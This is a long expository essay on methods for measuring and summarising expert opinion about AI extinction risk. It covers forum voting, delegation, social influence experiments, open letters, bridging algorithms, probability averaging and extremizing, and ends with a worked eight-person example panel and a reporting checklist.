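Karma-weighted votes are a reasonable way to decide which comments readers see first. But they are a circular measure of expert opinion, because people whose earlier comments were popular have more influence over which comments become popular.

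Since 2022, LessWrong readers have been able to cast two separate votes on a comment, one for whether they want to see more of this kind of thing and one for whether they agree with it. Agreement votes don't affect karma or the order of comments, so a well-argued comment that most readers disagree with can still appear near the top. The EA Forum later adopted the same system.

Agreement votes are much better evidence of what a forum's members believe, but the total doesn't show how many people agreed, because users can cast strong agreement votes too. One reader noticed a comment with an agreement score of −10 after a single vote. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, avoids this problem by showing how many people agreed and how many disagreed. When a comment makes several claims, nobody can tell which one the voters had in mind. To measure opinion, a site should put one claim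 in each statement, give everyone one equal vote, and offer "unsure" as an answer.

### Choosing between two statements

A site can also show people two statements at a time and ask which they find more convincing. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into a ranking. It gives each statement a strength, s, and assumes:

chance that a voter prefers statement i to statement j = sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ)

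Software then finds the strengths that best fit the votes. Suppose voters prefer X to Y in 20 of 30 comparisons and Y to Z in 72 of 80, and nobody has compared X with Z. If Z's strength is 1, Y's must be 9, because 9 ÷ (9 + 1) is 90%. X's must be 18, because 18 ÷ (18 + 9) is 67%. The model therefore predicts that 18 ÷ (18 + 1), or 95%, of voters would prefer X to Z.

Bradley-Terry accounts for the popularity of the statements each one is compared with, so a new statement can rise to the top after fairly few comparisons. A simple win rate would rank Y, which has won 82 of its 110 comparisons (75%), above X, which has won 20 of 30 (67%), only because most of Y's comparisons were with the unpopular Z.

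The strengths are only relative, so one statement still comes first even if voters think all three are false. The site therefore also needs a way for people to say whether they agree with each statement. The model assumes that one scale can describe everyone's preferences. If voters prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two to one, all three get the same strength, which hides the disagreement.

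Bradley-Terry strengths also make poor weights for experts, because they describe how often voters prefer one person to another and don't measure how much better that person's judgement is. If X, Y and Z were people weighted this way, X would get 64% of the total weight and Z under 4%.

### Delegated votes on YouCongress

Hector Perez Arenas's polling site YouCongress lets users vote directly or choose a list of delegates, who may be public figures. For each poll, an AI system searches for quotations from experts and public figures, and people check the sources. A figure's quotation determines how that figure's vote counts. If three of a user's five delegates support a proposal and two oppose it, the user's vote counts in favour, unless the user votes directly, which overrides the delegates.

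The site originally opened each poll with AI-generated opinions attributed to famous people. It removed these "digital twins" in September 2025 and now relies on sourced quotations. This was a large improvement because readers can check a quotation.

A good argument for delegating votes is that few people have time to study every question about AI, and many know someone whose judgement they trust more than their own. Delegation also lets a summary include people who would otherwise not vote, but a few delegates may decide the result.

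Suppose that 100 users vote on whether governments should ban superintelligence. Three vote directly in favour and seven vote directly against. Sixty delegate to F, whose quotation supports a ban, and 30 delegate to A, whose quotation opposes one. The proposal wins by 63 votes to 37. If F then changes sides, it loses by 97 to 3, although no user has changed their vote or delegation. The effective number of voices is 2.2.

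Delegation also multiplies coding errors. If an editor misreads F's quotation, the mistake changes 60 users' votes as well as F's record. An old quotation can have the same effect if F has since changed position. Users may also choose a delegate for reasons unrelated to the poll. For example, someone who trusts a campaigner on climate change might unintentionally give that person their vote on AI. Arenas has proposed separate lists of delegates for each topic, which would reduce this problem.

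He has also considered letting delegated votes pass along a chain, so that a vote lent to one person could move on to that person's own delegates. LiquidFeedback, which Interaktive Demokratie describes as one of the most prominent examples of this approach, already works this way. Chains let more people be represented, but they can concentrate votes on someone many of the original voters have never heard of. Andreas Nitsche argues, in a paper summarised by Interaktive Demokratie (2026), that the effects of delegation depend on the surrounding process of forming opinions as well as on the formal rules. On a site like YouCongress, it would matter whether users read the quotations before choosing delegates.

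A summary based on delegation should report the public figures' positions, the direct votes and the delegated votes separately. In the example, the public figures are evenly split, the direct voters oppose a ban by seven to three, and the delegated votes favour it by 60 to 30. Reporting only the combined result, 63 to 37 in favour, would leave out these differences.

### How exposure enters the total

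A vote total depends on how many people saw a statement as well as on how much they liked it:

votes = viewers × share of viewers who vote for it

A statement seen by 10,000 people and upvoted by 2% of them gets 200 votes, while one seen by 500 people and upvoted by 20% gets 100. The first ranks higher, although viewers of the second were ten times as likely to upvote it. Sites that put high-scoring items at the top then widen the gap, because those items get more viewers.

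One reader of LessWrong's FAQ complained that people who comment late have little chance of being noticed, and suggested ranking comments by this formula:

score = (upvotes + a) ÷ (views + b)

The ratio of a to b is the site's average approval rate. If that rate is 5%, with a set to 5 and b to 100, the first statement scores 205 ÷ 10,100, or 2.0%, and the second scores 105 ÷ 600, or 17.5%. A new comment with one view and one upvote scores 5.9% instead of 100%, so a single upvote can't put it at the top of the ranking.

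Dividing votes by views is a clear improvement, but the result still doesn't measure agreement. A viewer who doesn't vote may disagree, agree without bothering to click, or never have read the statement. The two audiences may also differ. If the 500 viewers all came from a newsletter for AI safety researchers, their 20% approval would be a poor guide to what the other 10,000 viewers would have thought.

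### When voters see earlier votes

People who can see the current score may vote in line with it. Muchnik et al. (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this with 101,281 comments on a news site where users vote on comments. For five months, they manipulated the ratings of randomly chosen comments, giving some an upvote as soon as they were posted. Because these comments were chosen at random, differences in quality can't explain the results.

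The planted upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment. For example, if 5% of viewers would normally have upvoted it, 6.6% did. The comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect, because the further downvotes they attracted were offset by upvotes from people who wanted to correct them. Taylor (2013), one of the experimenters, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the planted votes drew more people into voting, but that changes of opinion were also a significant part of the effect.

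It is hard to say how large the effect would be for AI risk. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that voters followed the planted upvotes on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on IT, economics or general news. AI risk could belong to either group. The experiment may understate the problem, because the site didn't sort comments by popularity. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the study, infers that the bias would be worse on a forum that does.

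An earlier study, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), tested sorting directly. Its 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the song and band names. The others joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with zero downloads, so their popularity developed independently in each world.

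Popular songs were more dominant in the worlds with visible download counts, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects grew when the experimenters sorted songs by popularity instead of arranging them at random. The best songs, judged by what people chose without seeing the counts, rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

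*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up experiment that reversed the popularity figures, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. Among the 12,207 participants, the false popularity of most songs became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar patterns among participants with different tastes and backgrounds.

Nobody can rerun a forum's history to find out which arguments rank highly because of a lucky start. If ranking arguments about AI works like ranking songs, the top argument is probably not terrible, but the order of the reasonable ones is partly chance. Chance would matter less if people judge arguments more carefully than pop songs, as they may, but it could matter more because it is harder to tell whether an argument about extinction is right than whether you enjoy a song.

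### Does influence make a group less accurate?

People may learn from one another's votes, so influence between voters isn't necessarily harmful. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their answers after seeing other participants' estimates. The estimates became more alike without the group becoming more accurate, and participants became more confident.

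The narrower range can also mislead outsiders. Suppose four people estimate a quantity as 30, 60, 90 and 180, and the true value is 150. If each moves halfway to the average of 90, the new estimates are 60, 75, 90 and 135. The average is still 90, but the true value now lies outside the range. Someone who treats the range as a guide to what is plausible would wrongly rule out 150.

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked participants to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, where everyone had equally many connections, a centralised network, where one person was connected to everyone else, or a control group with no contact. In decentralised networks, the average estimate reliably became more accurate, because people who started close to the truth tended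 to revise their answers less and so pulled the others towards it. In centralised networks, the central person had so much influence that the group's estimate was more likely to get worse.

Suppose that the other seven members of the eight-person panel see H's estimate, learn nothing else about AI, and move halfway towards it. The panel's mean rises from 22.9% to 58.9%. If the other seven see A's estimate instead, the mean falls to 11.5%.

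Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how people's initial estimates are spread around the truth. A central person can help a group whose average starts far from the truth, if that person's influence happens to pull the average closer to it.

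Ranked forums resemble centralised networks in that nearly everyone sees the top few comments. This is a reason to collect estimates privately before showing people what others think. People can then discuss their estimates, as long as the organisers publish the answers from both before and after the discussion. However, the organisers can't check whether discussion improved estimates of extinction risk, whereas the experimenters could check this for estimates of calories.

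### Signatures on open letters

People can vote for an open letter by signing it, but they have no way to vote against it. Organisers publish the signatories' names but seldom report how many people they asked or how many declined. Comparing letters by number of signatures is therefore misleading, especially when the letters invite different people to support different things.

**Three letters about advanced AI**

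| Letter | Who could sign | What it asked for | What a signer could still believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | AI scientists and other notable figures | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | The risk is only 1% |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Public figures, experts and the general public | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | The main danger is loss of jobs or freedom |
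| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | US support for an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of AI development | Nobody needs to slow down yet |

The 2025 statement makes a much stronger demand than the 2023 one. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents extinction as one of several concerns behind the 2025 statement, so a signature doesn't show which concern persuaded the signer.

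Its supporters were also unusually varied. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names former royals, conservative commentators and retired national security officials. That breadth is good evidence that concern about superintelligence crosses political lines, but weak evidence about expert opinion. A Change.org petition, *Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence*, describes the signatories as "over 800 experts", including Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. It also says that they want an "immediate global ban", but omits the conditions for lifting it.

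Pacing the Frontier comes closest to a poll of insiders. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they want the option of slowing down later, with outside help to make sure that every company does so. He said they don't want a pause, so their signatures shouldn't be counted as support for one.

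The share of insiders who support the letter is unknown. If 20,000 people had been eligible to sign, 1,200 signatures would mean that support could be anywhere from 6% to 100%, because people who didn't sign may have opposed the letter, missed it, disliked one phrase or worried about their employer's reaction. To narrow that range, organisers would have to send the text to a known list of people and let them answer "agree", "disagree" or "unsure" in private. That would turn the letter into a survey, and some people usually don't reply to surveys.

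### Repairing the vote

Random order gives every statement about the same chance of being seen, at least while the vote is open, but visible scores can still influence voters. In the song experiment, popular songs became more dominant even in the worlds that displayed songs in random order. Organisers should therefore hide the totals as well. Society Speaks' *Big questions* (2026), a set of online votes on AI governance, asks people to vote before it shows them the analysis. Even with the totals hidden, voters may know which opinion is popular among their colleagues or which argument comes from a famous scientist. Leaving names off the statements would conceal the scientist's identity, unless voters recognise the argument.

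Verifying voters' identities makes it harder for one person to vote many times. LessWrong bans voting from extra accounts, and its moderators can inspect voting patterns when they suspect abuse. But verification doesn't make the voters representative. The result on the panel's safety forum would still be 36.7% even if every voter were a real person with a doctorate.

Publishing approval rates with a margin of error makes small samples easier to recognise. Suppose nine of ten voters agree with one statement and 160 of 200 agree with another. The first has the higher approval rate, 90% against 80%. A standard method, the 95% Wilson interval, gives a range of 60% to 98% for the first and 74% to 85% for the second. Ranking statements by the lower end of the range puts the second one first, because the evidence for its popularity is stronger.

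Some sites draw conclusions from far fewer votes. Society Speaks' *Is Washington up to the challenge of A.I.?* (2026) offers an analysis of consensus once a discussion has seven participants, 20 votes and three votes on each statement. If all three voters agree with a statement, the interval runs from 44% to 100%, so a majority of the wider population might reject it. Even that range holds only if the three voters are a random sample.

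### Rewarding agreement across camps

Bridging methods give a high score to statements that appeal to people who usually disagree. On Polis, an online discussion tool, participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements. The software sorts participants into groups by their voting patterns, then looks for statements that every group supports, so a large group can't push a statement to the top on its own.

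Civic AI's *Polis Deliberation Mirror* (2026) shows a discussion of what kinds of AI use people would accept. Sixty-two participants cast 671 votes on 20 statements and formed three groups. The leading statement, that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them, had 94% support overall and 88% in the least supportive group. Each statement received about 34 votes on average, or 11 per group, so one or two people could change a group's percentage considerably. The leading statement is also easy to support, so agreement on it is weak evidence of where people stand on more divisive questions.

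X's Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to misleading posts, uses a similar idea without sorting people into fixed groups. In simplified form, it fits this equation to people's ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for raters who like a note because it suits their side. The rest is the note's own score, which determines whether the public sees it. Suppose 80% of raters are worried about AI and 20% are sceptical. One note gets 90% approval from the worried and 10% from the sceptics, or 74% overall. Another gets 70% from both. A plain vote ranks the first note higher, but a bridging method ranks the second higher because support for the first comes almost entirely from one side. In *My hopes for YouCongress.com*, a LessWrong user suggests applying this method to feedback on YouCongress.

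A simple bridging score for the eight-person panel is the smaller of each member's two vote totals. E then ranks first with 30 votes and D second with 25, while H has only two. Weighting by these scores gives an average of 12.1%, which is between the two forums' results.

That figure may be a useful starting point for a conversation between the forums, but there is no particular reason to think it is more accurate. Bridging favours people whom both sides can tolerate, so A and H lose influence even if one of them is right. If one camp had strong evidence that the other refused to accept, the method would give that evidence little weight. It would also score a mistake highly if both camps shared it.

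### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a method that can sometimes find the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The best-known example of this method is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who make this mistake expect most others to agree with them. Those who know the right answer also expect most others to say yes, because they can see why the mistake is tempting. Suppose 65% say yes, but people predicted on average that 75% would. "No" then has 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the method correctly chooses "no".

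The method depends on a well-informed minority who know both the truth and the common mistake. It is much harder to justify for AI risk, where people's predictions may just reflect the news. Suppose the panel votes on whether the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. E, F, G and H say yes, so the vote is tied at 50%. After a month of alarming headlines, the members might predict on average that 65% will say yes, and "no" would win because it got more votes than predicted. After a month of interviews with sceptics, they might predict 35%, and "yes" would win, although nobody's position had changed.

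Organisers could test whether the method beats an ordinary majority vote on questions about AI progress that now have answers. Success would show that some people know things about AI progress that the majority doesn't, but not that anyone has the same kind of knowledge about extinction.

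## Combining the positions and publishing the result

After recording the positions and choosing the weights, the organisers have to combine the numbers into a summary. They can do this in several ways, and the results can differ widely even when everyone counts equally. For the eight-person panel, the mean is 22.9%, the median is 7.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 8.5%.

### Three averages of the same eight answers

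The median is the middle answer. With an even number of people, it is the point halfway between the two middle answers (here D's 5% and E's 10%).

The geometric mean of odds takes more work. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. To combine the panel, multiply the eight odds, take the eighth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

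0.001001 × 0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 0.25 × 1 × 19 ≈ 0.0000000057

eighth root ≈ 0.0933

0.0933 ÷ (1 + 0.0933) ≈ 8.5%

The mean is the right figure for someone who thinks that exactly one of the eight is right but has no idea which. High estimates therefore affect it far more than low ones. If the other seven had all answered zero, H's 95% alone would still make the mean 11.9%. If A had said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the mean would fall by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The AI Impacts survey's mean was far above its median for the same reason.

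The geometric mean of odds gives very low and very high estimates equal influence because it depends on ratios. Lowering an estimate from 1% to 0.1% has as much effect as raising one from 50% to 91%, since each changes the odds about tenfold. Removing A from the panel raises the result from 8.5% to 15.1%, and removing H lowers it to 4.2%.

This sensitivity is a problem when someone answers exactly 0%, as some participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. A single zero makes the whole result zero, so editors usually replace it with a small number. If A had answered zero, the editor's arbitrary choice of replacement would affect the result more than most people's answers. Using 0.001% would give the panel 5.0%, and using 0.00001% would give 2.9%.

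*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a version of the geometric method as state of the art for combining forecasts. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities instead, using the example of a layperson who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

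The choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds matters more when the estimates are further apart. If one engineer gives a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing today and another gives it one in a billion, the mean is 5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.001%. A pedestrian who can't tell which engineer is right should stay off the bridge, so the mean is the better guide. But if the second engineer is confident because of X-rays of every joint, the low figure is based on evidence that barely affects the mean. People who put the risk from AI at 0.1% may know something that the others don't, or may just be overconfident, and nobody can settle which by scoring past extinction forecasts.

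The mean also has the practical advantage that its results add up. Suppose one person gives extinction 1% and permanent disempowerment without extinction 9%, or 10% in total, while another gives them 40% and 10%, or 50% in total. The geometric means of odds for the two outcomes are 7.6% and 9.5%, which add up to 17.1%, but asking about both outcomes in one question would give 25%. The mean is 30% either way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives this as its reason for reporting means instead of medians when experts divide 100% among several scenarios.

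The median is usually the safest single figure for describing a group, because half the group is on each side of it however extreme the tails are. Medians also improved accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. But the median doesn't show how high the estimates in the more worried half are. If E, F, G and H had all answered 10%, the panel's median would still be 7.5%, while its mean would fall to 6%.

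### When one figure hides two camps

The four panel members with at least ten AI safety papers gave 10%, 20%, 50% and 95%, all higher than the other four members' estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The group means are 43.8% and 2.0%, and the panel's mean is halfway between them, at 22.9%. Only F's estimate of 20% is close to that, so a reader who sees only the panel's mean might wrongly assume that all eight members are moderately worried.

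Organisers can check a headline figure by counting how many people gave an answer between half and double that figure. Only one of the eight panellists did so for the panel's mean, and two did for its median. When the count is this low, the organisers should present the two groups first and treat any overall average as a minor detail.

A single figure can hide wide disagreement among experts. LEAP's experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous problems in mathematics. The median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. About a year later, in November 2026, Mother Jones reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. One result doesn't prove that the optimistic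 quarter are better forecasters, but a reader who had seen only the median wouldn't have known about them.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

Some forecasters extremize an average after calculating it. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) defines this as shifting the average closer to its nearest extreme, so that 70% might become 80% and 30% might become 20%. The result can be more extreme than any panelist's estimate.

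*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains the logic with a coin whose bias is unknown, where every bias is equally likely. An expert who has seen one flip land heads should give the next flip a 67% chance of heads. If two experts saw the same flip, both say 67%, and the right combined answer is also 67%. If they saw different flips and both landed heads, each still says 67%, but someone who knows about both flips should say 75%. The experts give the same answers in both cases, so the right adjustment depends on how much their evidence overlaps.

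The usual method is to raise the combined odds to a power greater than 1. In the coin example, 67% is odds of 2 and 75% is odds of 3, so the right power is about 1.6. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), forecasts from close collaborators need little extremizing, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) adds that teams of superforecasters often need little or none, because their members already share most of what they know.

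Extremizing is a poor fit for AI risk because experts have mostly read the same public arguments, and there are no settled extinction questions from which to choose the power. Extremizing can also move the estimate in the wrong direction. In the coin example, both experts started at 50%, so new evidence moved them away from 50%. The two people in the first section started at 5% and rose to 20% on separate evidence, so the right combined answer is about 54%. Extremizing 20% away from 50% with a power of 1.5 instead gives 11%.

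Extremizing should push the average away from the experts' shared starting point, but people who disagree about AI risk don't share one. With a power of 1.5, the panel's average of 8.5% falls to 2.8% if the starting point is 50%, but rises to 22% if it is 1%. Organisers who publish an extremized figure should therefore state both the power and the starting point, though most would do better to publish the unadjusted average.

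### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out, and errors that everyone shares don't cancel. Let each of n experts have errors with the same variance, and let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The variance of their average is then:

variance of one expert × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With fully independent experts, r is zero and the variance is simply divided by n. Comparing the two cases gives the number of independent experts who would do as well as the real panel:

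equivalent independent experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces effective sample size to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. For 300 experts with a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 300 ÷ (1 + 299 × 0.3), or about 3.3.

**How many independent experts a panel is worth**

| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
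|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 300 | 300 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from ten experts to 300 adds the equivalent of about 0.6 of an independent expert. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains that adding experts shrinks the loss from individual errors but leaves the loss from correlation unchanged. A bigger survey still helps describe what researchers believe, since that requires an accurate sample of opinions, not independent ones, but it does much less to improve an estimate of the risk.

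The effective number of voices depends only on the weights, so it leaves out the correlation between experts. Using it in place of n in the correlation formula accounts for both. With equal weights and a correlation of 0.3, the eight-person panel is equivalent to 2.6 independent experts. Weighted by followers, the panel has 2.6 effective voices and is equivalent to only 1.8 independent experts.

Researchers can measure the correlation between judges' errors when they know the right answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models labelled 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Shared Item-Level Error* also cites evidence that more capable models make more strongly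 correlated errors. If the four AI models in the Forecasting Research Institute's catastrophe forecast had the same correlation of 0.39, they would be worth only 1.8 independent forecasters.

For human forecasts of extinction, r is unknown because nobody knows the errors, and it can't be inferred from the spread of answers. If everyone on a panel makes the same false assumption about how AI will develop, their answers can still differ widely for other reasons, and the average will contain the full shared error. The best available evidence comes from questions that now have answers, and it suggests that forecasters do share errors. Superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament both underestimated all four measures of AI progress.

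None of this justifies replacing a panel with a single expert. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) calls a crowd wise if its combined judgement has a smaller expected squared error than a randomly chosen member's. If every member is equally likely to be chosen, the expected squared error of a plain average is never larger than the random member's. If no catastrophe happens, the panel's mean of 22.9% will have a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.05, compared with an average of 0.15 for its members. If one does happen, the scores will be 0.59 and 0.69. The mean does better in both cases, though some individual members will do better still.

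### Why agreement is hard to interpret

People can agree because each found good evidence, because they read the same essay, or because they joined a field that attracts people with that view. The answers look the same in all three cases. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that people who decide separately still tend to rely on similar information, and that social influence can make their shared errors worse.

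Mother Jones describes the nonprofits that mainly fear existential risks from AI as "a small world". It quotes warnings from Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who are married to each other. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, though it takes no money from those companies. People with such ties can pass on mistakes, but they can also pass on knowledge about unreleased models, so the ties alone are not a reason to discount anyone's view.

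Sceptics also belong to close-knit groups. Superforecasters have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. Many machine learning researchers trained in the same departments, review one another's papers and remember the same failed predictions about AI. Economists, whose doubts about rapid change carry weight with governments, are a close community too, and 41 of the 46 in one American panel's poll on AI work at six universities.

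Each side can also depend on a single document. In November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Later that month, OpenAI published research that found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. According to Mother Jones, the first report alarmed people who were already worried, and the second strengthened the case of critics who doubt a runaway acceleration. If ten people raised their estimates because of METR's report and ten lowered theirs because of OpenAI's, a survey would record 20 changes of mind based on only two pieces of evidence.

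An unweighted mean can be badly wrong when some panel members got their views from another member. If four of G's colleagues, who all learned their views from G, join the eight-person panel and answer 50%, the mean rises from 22.9% to 31.9%. The effective number of voices also rises, from 8 to 12, so the summary appears to have improved, although it contains no new evidence.

Organisers can't measure exactly how much respondents' opinions depend on one another, but they can ask each respondent which arguments and people influenced them most. They can also recalculate the result with one vote per employer or research group. If the result hardly changes, dependence within those groups has little effect on it. Agreement between people who trained in different fields and read different things is stronger evidence than equal agreement within one organisation.

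### How two quotations can distort a count

Readers often remember quotations better than percentages. Journalists who quote one expert on each side can therefore suggest an even split where there isn't one, a problem known as false balance. Research reported by Northwestern University (2022) found that such coverage can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change.

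The obvious remedy is to print the full count next to the quotations. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether that is enough. In the most relevant experiment, 393 people saw how a panel of economists had voted on one of four statements. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules on cars' fuel economy. The panel was divided on the other two, including one about the minimum wage. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a comment from an economist on each side.

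The paired comments made people see less agreement on the statements where economists largely agreed, even with the exact percentages in front of them, but made little difference where economists were divided. People who read the comments were also less likely to think economists agreed enough on the first kind of statement to guide government policy. The effect was modest, and it wasn't clear on one of the three measures of perceived agreement, which asked how 20 more economists would vote.

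Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews, where the extra comments came from the most positive and the most negative critics. In one, participants rated how much the critics agreed. The average rating was 3.6 for people who saw only the count, 2.5 for those who also read the two extreme reviews, and 4.5 for those who read two typical reviews instead. Typical reviews therefore also distorted people's impressions, by making the critics seem to agree more.

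Expert opinion on AI extinction is much more divided than economists' opinion on carbon taxes, so an article that quotes both sides doesn't necessarily create false balance. The film experiment is the closer comparison. Quoting only A (0.1%) and H (95%) makes the panel look split between two extremes, although six of its eight members fall between them, and quoting only D and E makes the panel look as if it nearly agrees. Koehler suggests testing whether comments chosen in proportion to the experts' actual views would reduce the distortion. Until then, editors can at least quote people from the low, middle and high parts of the range, and say where each of them falls.

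### Polls that publish two versions

The economists in Koehler's experiment belonged to a panel that the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school now runs. The Center regularly polls over 80 American and European economists, who can agree, disagree or say they are uncertain, and who rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* also defines vague words. Since September 2022, "substantial" has meant an effect large enough to matter for the behaviour involved.

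The centre publishes the plain result and then a version weighted by confidence, along with every economist's vote. In the Clark Center's *Regulating AI*, the panel considered whether it is better to assess AI's potential harms by putting it on the market than by trying to slow its development. Thirty-six economists gave an opinion, and their published votes give these results:

**Economists on assessing AI's harms through the market**

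| | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 22% | 47% | 31% |
| Weighted by confidence | 24% | 40% | 36% |

Confidence weights make the panel look more decided, because people who take a side tend to be more confident than those who don't. The effective number of voices falls only from 36 to 28, so no small group controls the result. The weights are harder to interpret. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford and Larry Samuelson of Yale both answered "uncertain", Hoxby with a confidence of 10 and Samuelson with a confidence of 1. Hoxby may be sure that nobody can know, while Samuelson may have no firm view, but Hoxby's answer counts ten times as much. Confidence is also a doubtful sign of accuracy, since the specialists in Burgman's workshops were poor judges of how well they would do.

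Because both versions are published, readers can see that the choice of weights makes little difference here. They can't check this when an article repeats only one version. In May 2026, the Clark Center asked whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries within ten years, and again published both versions. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) gives only the weighted one, in which almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed.

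The "uncertain" option is as useful as the double reporting. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that 46% of its American panel, weighted by confidence, expected AI to raise income growth substantially over ten years, while 8% disagreed and 47% were uncertain. Without the "uncertain" option, the headline might have been that economists expect an AI boom by nearly six to one.

### A procedure for publication

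1. State the aim and the population in the first sentence. Pew Research Center left its survey of AI experts unweighted because there are no reliable figures for the make-up of that population, and said that the results represent only the experts who responded.
2. Give the size of each group and the dates of the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* divides its 560 respondents into 401 ordinary Americans or other members of the public, 69 economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, and 38 people with excellent forecasting records, and dates the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Without that breakdown, a reader couldn't tell that the public would make up 72% of a combined average.
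3. Show every answer, or at least the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, separately for each group. If people gave ranges, show those too. On LEAP's questions, about half of the total variation came from individual experts' own uncertainty, which a chart of their best guesses would leave out.
4. Put the unweighted result first, because it requires the fewest decisions by the organisers. Choose the opening chart with equal care, since many readers won't look further. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* lets readers switch between the share of experts who chose "catastrophic", the average severity and the full distribution, but it opens with the first of these.
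5. Put every weighting that the organisers tried in one table, including those that gave awkward results. Otherwise they could try ten and publish the one they like.
6. Recalculate each result with one person left out at a time, and report the largest change.
7. Report the effective number of voices for each weighting, and state that it doesn't account for shared sources.

The panel's table would look like this. Without H, for example, the equal-weight mean is 88.1 ÷ 7, or 12.6%.

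**All results for the eight-person panel (all figures invented)**

| Method | Result (%) | Effective number of voices | Largest change from leaving one person out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, mean | 22.9 | 8.0 | 12.6 without H |
| Equal weights, median | 7.5 | 8.0 | 5 or 10, depending on who leaves |
| Equal weights, geometric mean of odds | 8.5 | 8.0 | 15.1 without A |
| h-index | 10.9 | 4.1 | 5.8 without F |
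| AI safety papers | 41.0 | 4.4 | 27.6 without H |
| Test results | 6.3 | 3.3 | 8.6 without B |
| Followers | 20.4 | 2.6 | 40.6 without A |
| Votes, safety forum | 36.7 | 5.3 | 25.0 without H |
| Votes, machine-learning forum | 5.5 | 5.2 | 7.9 without A |
| Smaller of the two vote totals | 12.1 | 6.0 | 9.4 without G |

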